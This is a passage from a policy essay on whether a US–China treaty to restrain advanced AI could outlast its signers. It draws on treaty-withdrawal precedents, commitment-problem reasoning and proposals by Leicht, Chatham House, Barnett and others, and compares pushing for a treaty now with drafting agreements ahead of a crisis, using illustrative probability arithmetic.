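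The coalition could make a better argument from Reagan's last two years in office than from Trump's ratings. Reagan's party lost the Senate in November 1986, the Iran–Contra scandal hurt his standing and he couldn't run again, yet he signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. A president who will soon leave office can accept political damage that a candidate would avoid. Reagan's weakness may have made a success more welcome, but he had first proposed the treaty's ban in 1981, long before he was in trouble. Trump has expressed no comparable wish for a ban on superintelligence.

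An unpopular president also has safer ways to use the public's concern about AI. In the CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, while 32% wanted them to continue. Trump could respond with a domestic law on testing or data centres and claim the credit without waiting for Xi. His turn towards "minimal" guardrails after the midterm defeat looks more like this kind of cautious adjustment than a gamble on a treaty.

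### How a president leaves a treaty

The US Constitution sets out how the president and the Senate make a treaty but not who can end one. The Supreme Court had a chance to settle this in *Goldwater v. Carter* in 1979. President Carter had recognised the communist government in Beijing and given notice that he would end the American defence treaty with Taiwan, as the treaty's terms allowed. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued because Carter had not asked for their consent.

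A district judge agreed with Goldwater, but an appeals court sided with Carter. The Supreme Court ordered the lower courts to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that the president and Congress had to resolve themselves. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early for a ruling, because Congress as a whole had not yet challenged the president. The treaty ended on 1 January 1980. Later presidents have also withdrawn from treaties on their own authority.

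Three exits since then are especially relevant to an AI agreement:

| Agreement | Approval in the US | Time in force before the US left | Main American reasons | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Senate, 88 to 2 | 30 years, until 2002 | Bush wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran | Russia abandoned the START II treaty and later built weapons to get past the defences |
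| Iran nuclear deal | None, as a political commitment | 28 months, until 2018 | Trump objected that its limits would expire and that it left out missiles | Iran began to break the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021, against a limit of 3.67% |
| INF Treaty | Senate, 93 to 5 | 31 years, until 2019 | Russia had tested and deployed a forbidden missile, and China was free to build as many as it liked | The US sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines in 2024, and Russia fired a new one at Ukraine |

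The two treaties that the Senate approved lasted more than ten times as long as the Iran deal. With only three cases, the difference may be due more to circumstances than to Senate approval. Republican presidents signed both treaties and Republican presidents later withdrew from them, so a treaty isn't safe just because a later president belongs to the same party as the one who signed it.

Trump left the INF Treaty after Washington had accused Russia of cheating for years, and its NATO allies agreed with the accusation. He left the Iran deal even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. For Beijing, the Iran deal is the more worrying precedent for an AI treaty, because it shows that compliance may not be enough to keep an American president in an agreement.

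Like the INF Treaty, a two-country AI agreement would leave out third parties. It would lose much of its value if developers elsewhere could build equally powerful systems, and either government could give this as its reason for leaving.

Withdrawal doesn't always end cooperation. Presidents George W. Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads in May 2002, about three weeks before the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect. Agreements can also collapse without a formal withdrawal. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its nuclear facilities in exchange for fuel and reactors. The deal had broken down by 2002, after Bush took a tougher line, the US came to suspect North Korea of running a secret uranium programme, and each side accused the other of breaking its promises.

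### What China would concede to a temporary partner

If Trump signed an AI treaty in 2027, another president would take over within two years. China's leaders would have to decide how much to give up for an agreement that might not last.

Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem. Two governments may both prefer a deal to a fight and still fail to reach one, because neither can guarantee that it will keep its word when its position changes. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that this mechanism explains several routes to war better than the usual explanation, that states misjudge each other. The problem is worst when a large, rapid shift in power is possible. Advanced AI might cause such a shift, so the first country to leave a halt could gain an advantage before the other caught up.

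Suppose China gains G if an agreement lasts and loses L if it complies and the United States then leaves. If p is the chance that the United States stays, China should accept only when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as p > L / (G + L). Let a strict halt be worth 10 to China if it lasts and cost it 20 if it doesn't, because China would have dismantled data centres that it could not quickly rebuild. Let a mild agreement on testing be worth 3 if it lasts and cost 2 if it doesn't. These values are again invented.

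| Chance that the US stays | Value of the strict halt to China | Value of the mild agreement to China | China's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +4 | +2 | The strict halt |
| 50% | −5 | +0.5 | The mild agreement |
| 30% | −11 | −0.5 | No agreement |

China's view of the danger from AI is the same in every row. Only its trust in American promises changes, and that is enough to move it from supporting a halt to preferring something much weaker. In Putnam's terms, expecting the United States to reverse course shrinks China's win-set before the talks begin.

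In the 2021 and 2022 talks on restoring the Iran nuclear deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later US president would leave the deal again. President Biden couldn't give one because he had no power to bind his successor. The talks failed, though other disputes also contributed.

Beijing would probably respond by offering only reversible concessions. It can restart a paused training run within weeks, but it can't recover secrets that inspectors have already seen. A treaty limited to such concessions would be easier to sign but also easier to abandon. American negotiators would have the same doubts about China, where the Party leadership can change course without a public vote.

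### Making an agreement outlast its signers

Leaders usually have something to gain from the treaties they sign, so advocates who refused to work with self-interested leaders would get few treaties. Nixon signed his agreements in Moscow less than six months before he stood for re-election, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons so that he could rescue the Soviet economy.

The peace treaty between Egypt and Israel has outlasted the leaders who signed it. Sadat and Begin shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1978 and signed the treaty the following March. Soldiers opposed to the peace murdered Sadat in 1981, and Egypt later overthrew two presidents, but every government since has kept the treaty. Egypt got the Sinai peninsula back, international observers watch the border, and Egypt's army receives about $1.3 billion a year in American aid. These continuing benefits explain why Sadat's successors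 kept the treaty much better than his personal motives for signing it do. An AI treaty that Trump signed out of vanity could also last if it gave later governments reasons to keep it.

Advocates have several ways to create such reasons. Senate approval would show Beijing that the treaty had at least some support in both parties, although it did not save the ABM or INF treaties. Congress could go further by restricting withdrawal. In December 2023 it barred the president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. Marco Rubio, later Trump's secretary of state, co-wrote that rule. A similar clause for AI would give Congress a much stronger case than Goldwater had, though no court has yet ruled on such a clause.

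If Congress wrote the treaty's limits into domestic law, for example by banning certain training runs, they would remain in force after a president withdrew the US from the treaty. The president might still decline to enforce them. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the US, but in 2025 Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it. Enforcement would depend less on the president if the law also let states or injured citizens sue.

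An international inspection body would help reduce the fear of cheating. Its records could expose a violation early, or show that an accusation was only an excuse for leaving the treaty. But inspectors couldn't have kept the US in the Iran deal, because Trump's main complaint was about the deal's terms.

Benefiting powerful domestic groups may be the best way to protect an agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gained the support of manufacturers that expected to sell the replacements. In 2020 Congress passed, and Trump signed, a law to cut a related group of chemicals that warm the climate. In September 2022 the Senate approved an international amendment on the same chemicals by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, after American manufacturers had lobbied for it. This shows that a treaty with industry support can win 67 votes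 even in a divided Senate.

Governments would find it harder to win this kind of support for an AI treaty. A chemical company could replace one product with another, but a company whose investors expect ever more capable AI has no equally profitable substitute for it. Governments could let companies go on selling their existing models, pay them for safety work and keep out foreign competitors that broke the rules. These measures would satisfy some companies under a moderate agreement, but under a decades-long halt the most valuable AI companies would probably keep lobbying governments to withdraw.

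The treaty needs support from both parties to win Senate approval, and that support would also make a reversal less likely. But the coalition is presenting the treaty to Trump as a personal triumph, and the more it looks like one, the less reason Democrats have to vote for it or to defend it after 2029. Republicans similarly felt no attachment to Obama's deal with Iran. Trump would have to let Democratic senators help write the text and claim some of the credit, so that a Democratic successor who left the treaty would be rejecting her own party's work.

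## Should advocates push now or prepare for a later opening?

Building support in both parties takes years, and advocates disagree about whether they have that long. Some want to press for a treaty while Trump and Xi keep meeting. Others expect governments to refuse until AI does serious harm, and would draft agreements now to have ready when it does. But by then chips and algorithms may have spread too far for anyone to enforce limits. One proposal is to sign a treaty now whose limits apply only once AI becomes dangerous.

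### Why Leicht expects agreements only after harm

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht considers preventive agreements nearly impossible, partly because the main governments want different things. Washington can regulate American companies by itself, so it needs little from other countries. Beijing can't lead alone, because countries that depend on American chips and models would be afraid to follow it. Both would have to show inspectors things they regard as secret. Middle powers such as Britain know less about AI than the two governments they would be trying to restrain.

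Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. At the end of the Biden administration, the US announced a plan to sort countries into three tiers of access to its best AI chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split the European Union between tiers. Leicht thinks governments that understood the stakes would have bargained furiously for a better tier. The European Commission objected publicly, but nothing like a diplomatic crisis followed.

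His main objection is that a treaty would take years to negotiate, and governments would probably change their minds several times in that period. The EU AI Act almost failed after such a change. Technical officials began it as a product safety law, but after ChatGPT was released, ministers and heads of government took over, saw the subject as one of economic strategy and security, and reopened compromises that their own officials had reached.

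Trump's change of tone between September and November 2026 supports this objection, because American officials would have had to rewrite any negotiating position within two months. But it also shows that a president's change of mind can help advocates.

Leicht expects real agreements to come from emergencies, such as AI-designed pathogens, powerful AI in the hands of a rogue state, a race that becomes too expensive (as the naval race had by 1922) or mass migration after economic disruption. Heads of government would settle the terms at late-night summits, with whatever advisers they could find. He therefore wants specialists to write short proposals in advance, in the language of the officials who would use them. Each should be modular, so that leaders can adopt only some parts. A two-page draft on pathogens, for example, might oblige governments to warn each other of an attack, suspend access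 to the AI model involved and inspect companies that make DNA to order. Leaders who rejected inspections could still adopt the first two obligations.

He also wants advocates to brief countries that often host or mediate talks, such as Switzerland and Qatar, so that they learn about AI before an emergency.

This approach suits some dangers much better than others. After a cyberattack, leaders would probably sign an agreement on cyberattacks, but Leicht accepts that many issues would never get one. Superintelligence may be among them, because if the first unmistakable sign of danger is an AI system that humans can no longer stop, it will be too late for a summit to help.

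### What Chatham House would have ready

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, reach a similar diagnosis for Chatham House, a British policy institute. They call preparing for a crisis "second-best" to acting early, but think it may be the only way to get binding rules. They compare three past crises:

| Crisis | International result | Their explanation |
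|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Stricter bank standards (Basel III) and the Financial Stability Board | It hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood the cause, and central banks and the G20 already existed |
| WannaCry, 2017, malicious software that locked over 200,000 computers in a day | Very little, though Britain improved its own defences | No international body had authority or a plan |
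| COVID-19 | Little that lasted | Governments disputed its origin and blamed each other, and the World Health Organization was weak |

On this account, a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers, people trust the relevant experts and an institution is already in place. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 had a fairly clear cause, but an American company's AI carried it out against another company that does much of its business in America. China suffered no comparable harm, so the attack gave Beijing little reason to accept burdensome limits.

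Even the financial crisis did not produce a treaty. It produced Basel III, a set of standards that countries choose to write into their own laws. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which Wilkinson and colleagues also cite, is a better precedent. It shows that a crisis can produce binding rules quickly, though not necessarily strict ones. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two binding conventions, helped by guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published. The conventions required countries to report accidents and arranged for them to help each other, but did not limit the building of reactors.

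Wilkinson and colleagues recommend six steps:

1. Write treaties and modular agreements in advance, with "red lines" whose breach would put them into use.
2. Give AI safety institutes an official role in emergencies, and give governments emergency powers that courts can review.
3. Build the technical means to shut down AI systems, block dangerous outputs and distribute repairs.
4. Practise explaining a crisis to the public and identifying its cause jointly with other countries.
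5. Set up private channels between governments and between technical experts.
6. Get AI companies to share more of what they know about their systems' abilities and failures.

Their example of a ready draft is the American-led amendment on refrigerant chemicals that the US Senate approved in 2022. The draft was complete years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016. This is good evidence for drafting early, but it is weak evidence for waiting because no sudden disaster preceded its adoption.

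The first step is also difficult because Wilkinson and colleagues want states to agree beforehand on the main obligations, the wording and the general approach to enforcement, which is most of the work of negotiating a treaty. They hope governments will be more flexible while nobody is asking them to sign. Outsiders can write Leicht's drafts without that cooperation, but then no government will have agreed to anything when the crisis begins.

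### How waiting could make limits unenforceable

Both plans depend on governments still being able to restrain AI when the crisis comes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how they could lose that ability. Barnett works at MIRI and wants to keep the regime in its draft agreement possible.

He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a disaster, greatly help someone build a model that could, or be modified to do either. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so governments have a much better chance of preventing the training than of controlling the finished model.

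#### The spread of hardware

Most AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Smuggling and ordinary sales are gradually spreading those chips around the world. The number of chips that governments can't locate matters more than the share. If the world had 10 million AI chips and governments could locate 98% of them, the other 200,000 would still be enough for a very large training run.

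Hidden chips would not need to be in one building, because researchers are getting better at training a model across separate sites. Secret military data centres are another problem, because a government would have to convince its rival that it was not using them to train anything forbidden.

#### Better algorithms

Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. This would soon undermine a fixed limit such as the MIRI draft's. Suppose that a dangerous ability needs 10^24 operations today, which is the draft's ceiling for a training run. Suppose also that the 16 Nvidia H100 chips the draft lets people keep unmonitored together perform about 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second.

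| When training starts | Training time if the need falls 3 times a year | If it falls 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 years | 5 years |
| In one year | 20 months | 30 days |
| In two years | 7 months | 12 hours |

The fastest rate may not last, but even the slowest would bring the training within reach of a small hidden group in about two years. Governments could enforce the MIRI draft's limits on research by tracking the fairly small number of leading human researchers, but this would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

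#### The release of dangerous models

The best openly available models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once a developer publishes a model, no government can recall it. Developers also make many copies of a model during training, and even if a dangerous model is never published, nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

Barnett lists 15 ways of losing the option to restrain AI and judges how far each could be reversed:

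| Could governments reverse it? | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | Better algorithms, the creation or release of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Untracked chips, training across many sites, a society that depends on AI |
| Possible | 4 | Refusal of inspections, the political influence of AI companies |

All five changes in the first row are technical, while three of the four in the last row are political. This is a serious objection to waiting for better politics, because leaders who refuse inspections today could accept them in 2030, but they could not undo five years of progress in algorithms.

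The number of developers may also grow. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, estimates that about two dozen organisations in the US and China are at the frontier, whereas American trade measures had to deal with some 50,000 exporters. It argues that a rule agreed now would be much easier to enforce than one agreed in five years.

Barnett can't say when restraint will become impossible. He concludes that governments should act early, but the same reasoning would apply in any year, so it has some of the weakness of the Baruch coalition's moving deadlines. He asks for far less than the coalition does, though, so a mistake about the date would cost less. He proposes five measures that stop well short of a halt:

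- Find existing AI chips, build location tracking into new ones and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- Keep chip production in a few places.
- Develop ways to check what chips are doing without exposing everything else.
- Make companies report their models' abilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips, and protect employees who speak out.
- Talk to China, and exchange information about data centres and AI progress.

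The second measure could hinder the fifth. It relies on export controls, and the China Focus essay argues that earlier controls strengthened Beijing's determination to make its own chips, which would disperse production further. Concentrating data centres and chip production could also help a small group use advanced AI to seize power, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading them across democratic countries. Several large sites in different democracies might satisfy both aims, but governments would have to decide the minimum number.

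### Signing now, with limits that apply later

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty, which would work in four steps:

1. National AI safety institutes set a threshold of training compute and revise it as technology changes.
2. A developer that crosses the threshold must let public auditors examine the model during development, including its internal workings. Accredited private firms can audit the developer's security and management.
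3. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the member governments must make the developer pause.
4. Governments check compliance through chip sales, energy use, reports from companies that rent out computing power, and inspections.

Unlike the MIRI draft, this would let a developer train a very large model if the auditors were satisfied. Scholefield and colleagues leave the institutes to set the threshold. Earlier proposals they review set it between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

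An opinion article in the South China Morning Post urged Trump and Xi to sign a conditional treaty of this kind and claimed that it would solve "the timing problem", meaning that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. Such a treaty deals with that problem fairly well, since a government that expects the danger in 2028 and one that expects it in 2040 can accept the same text.

The timing problem Leicht raises is that governments change their minds while negotiating. The conditional treaty helps only a little. Institutes could update the technical rules without reopening the whole agreement, but governments would still have to settle who may order a pause. A government that had come to see AI as the basis of its military power would be reluctant to let foreign experts stop its best project.

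The delay also makes the treaty easier to sign than to keep. Suppose a sceptical government would lose 100 units if the limits stopped its leading developer, and sees a 10% chance of that happening within five years. Its expected loss at signing is 10 units. When a model is about to fail the audit, the expected loss rises to nearly 100, and the government may want to leave the treaty just when the other side most needs it to hold.

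This then depends on having a good test, and the British AI safety institute has said that current evaluations can't certify that a system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti, who observes that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous in practice, because answering biology questions, for example, is much easier than helping an amateur build a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince politicians, such as a trial of whether non-experts with AI could make a bioweapon.

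The proposed terms require developers to convince the institutes that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does pose one. Many important cases would fall in between, so a treaty would have to specify whether development stops or continues when the evidence is inconclusive.

Scholefield and colleagues partly share Leicht's pessimism. They concede that the public and politicians may respond only to actual harm, so they want companies to start reporting incidents before any treaty exists.

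### A worked comparison

Simple arithmetic can show where the choice between pushing and preparing turns. All the numbers in this comparison are illustrative. Suppose that pushing now for a strict treaty has a 1% chance of success. Preparing succeeds only if a suitable crisis happens (30%), governments then agree a treaty (10%) and its limits are still enforceable (50%):

0.30 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.015, or 1.5%

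Preparing looks half as good again, but fairly small changes reverse the ranking:

| Assumption | Starting value | Value at which the strategies tie |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing now succeeds | 1% | 1.5% |
| A suitable crisis happens | 30% | 20% |
| Governments agree a treaty in the crisis | 10% | 6.7% |
| Limits are still enforceable | 50% | 33% |

Barnett's argument applies to the last row. If the chance that limits are enforceable starts at 100% and falls by a fifth each year, it will be 51% after three years and 33% after five. Preparing would then be the better choice only if the crisis came within about five years. If chip tracking and similar measures slowed the decline to a tenth a year, the chance that limits are enforceable would be 59% after five years, and preparing for a crisis at that point would have a 1.8% chance of success.

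The calculation also treats the last two conditions as unrelated, although the disasters most likely to frighten governments may be those that leave them least able to act. Imagine two equally likely kinds of crisis:

| Kind of crisis | Governments agree | Limits are enforceable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident that its developer contains | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| An attack with a model that anyone can download | 15% | 20% | 3% |

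The averages are still 10% and 50%, but the chance that both conditions hold is 3.5% instead of 5%. Multiplying that by the 30% chance of a crisis gives 1.05%, so preparing loses nearly all of its advantage.

#### The cost of a failed attempt

Advocates could push first and prepare in case they fail. If pushing took nothing away from preparation, the total chance of success would be 1% + 99% × 1.5%, or about 2.5%. But a failed attempt could damage the later one. It might bring opponents together, as California's SB 1047 did, or turn the treaty into one party's cause. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban may also stockpile chips beforehand, which would make the ban harder to enforce.

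With unlimited resources, an early attempt would still be worthwhile unless its failure cut the later chance by about two thirds. Advocates' resources are small, so it is more realistic to assume that they split their money between the two, and that half the money gives each attempt 70% of the chance it would have with all of it. If an early failure didn't reduce the later chance, the total chance would be 0.7% + 99.3% × 1.05%, or about 1.7%. Splitting the money beats putting everything into preparation only if failure would cut the later chance by less than 23%.

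An early attempt can also help even if it fails, as the rejected proposals behind the 1963 test ban and the INF Treaty did. A failed quiet offer between governments is probably more useful than a public campaign for a halt that loses badly in the Senate, because officials can revive the offer without admitting that they changed sides.

### Work that is useful either way

The ranking depends on numbers that nobody knows, so work that helps both strategies is a safer investment than work that helps only one.

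| Work | Use in negotiations now | Use after a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Short draft clauses on particular dangers | Officials can add one to a summit text | Leaders can adopt one within days |
| Chip tracking and monitoring | Makes promises easier to verify | Keeps limits enforceable |
| Incident reporting | Gives sceptical officials evidence | Helps to establish the cause quickly |
| Convincing tests of dangerous abilities | Supply the trigger for a conditional treaty | Show which other models share the danger |
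| Contact between American and Chinese experts | Reveals disagreements before formal talks | Gives each side someone it already trusts |

The Baruch coalition's profiles of people close to Trump will lose most of their value when he leaves office, whereas a good method of checking what a chip is doing would be useful to any president. Crisis exercises mainly help advocates prepare for a later opening, although they can also show officials which treaty clauses they would regret not having.

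### Agreements written in haste

The comparison so far counts any treaty as a success, but a treaty written in a crisis may be worse than one negotiated calmly. If it were worth half as much, the 1.5% for preparing would count as only 0.75%, which is less than the figure for pushing now.

Leicht uses the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. Public anger at Germany dominated the talks in 1919, leaders ignored their experts, and he thinks the terms contributed to the collapse of German democracy. Many historians think the treaty gets too much of the blame. The negotiators had more than five months, so anger was a bigger problem than lack of time, and having drafts ready does little to calm anger. After an AI attack that killed thousands, a government might care more about punishing the country the model came from than about preventing another attack.

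Time did matter in the Cuban missile crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy's view that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". President Kennedy's government had almost a week before it announced its response, and in that time many advisers who first favoured an air strike came to support a naval blockade.

A rushed AI agreement could set a fixed compute limit that better algorithms soon make useless, or hand emergency powers to a few governments and companies that later refuse to give them up. It could also leave out countries that it affects. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little say in the financial rules written after 2008, and recommend helping such countries prepare for an AI crisis.

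An expiry date would make governments revisit a hasty agreement, as the five-year term of SALT I did, but it wouldn't guarantee that they correct it. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in early 2006.

Drafts help most when they fit the crisis that happens, and a text about pathogens would be of little use after an AI-driven financial crash. Leicht therefore wants many short drafts for many possible triggers, whereas the MIRI draft is one long agreement built around a halt. Its supporters could make it more useful in an emergency by separating the rules on finding and monitoring chips from the halt itself. Leaders could then adopt those rules at once, and inspectors could start counting chips while governments debated the rest.
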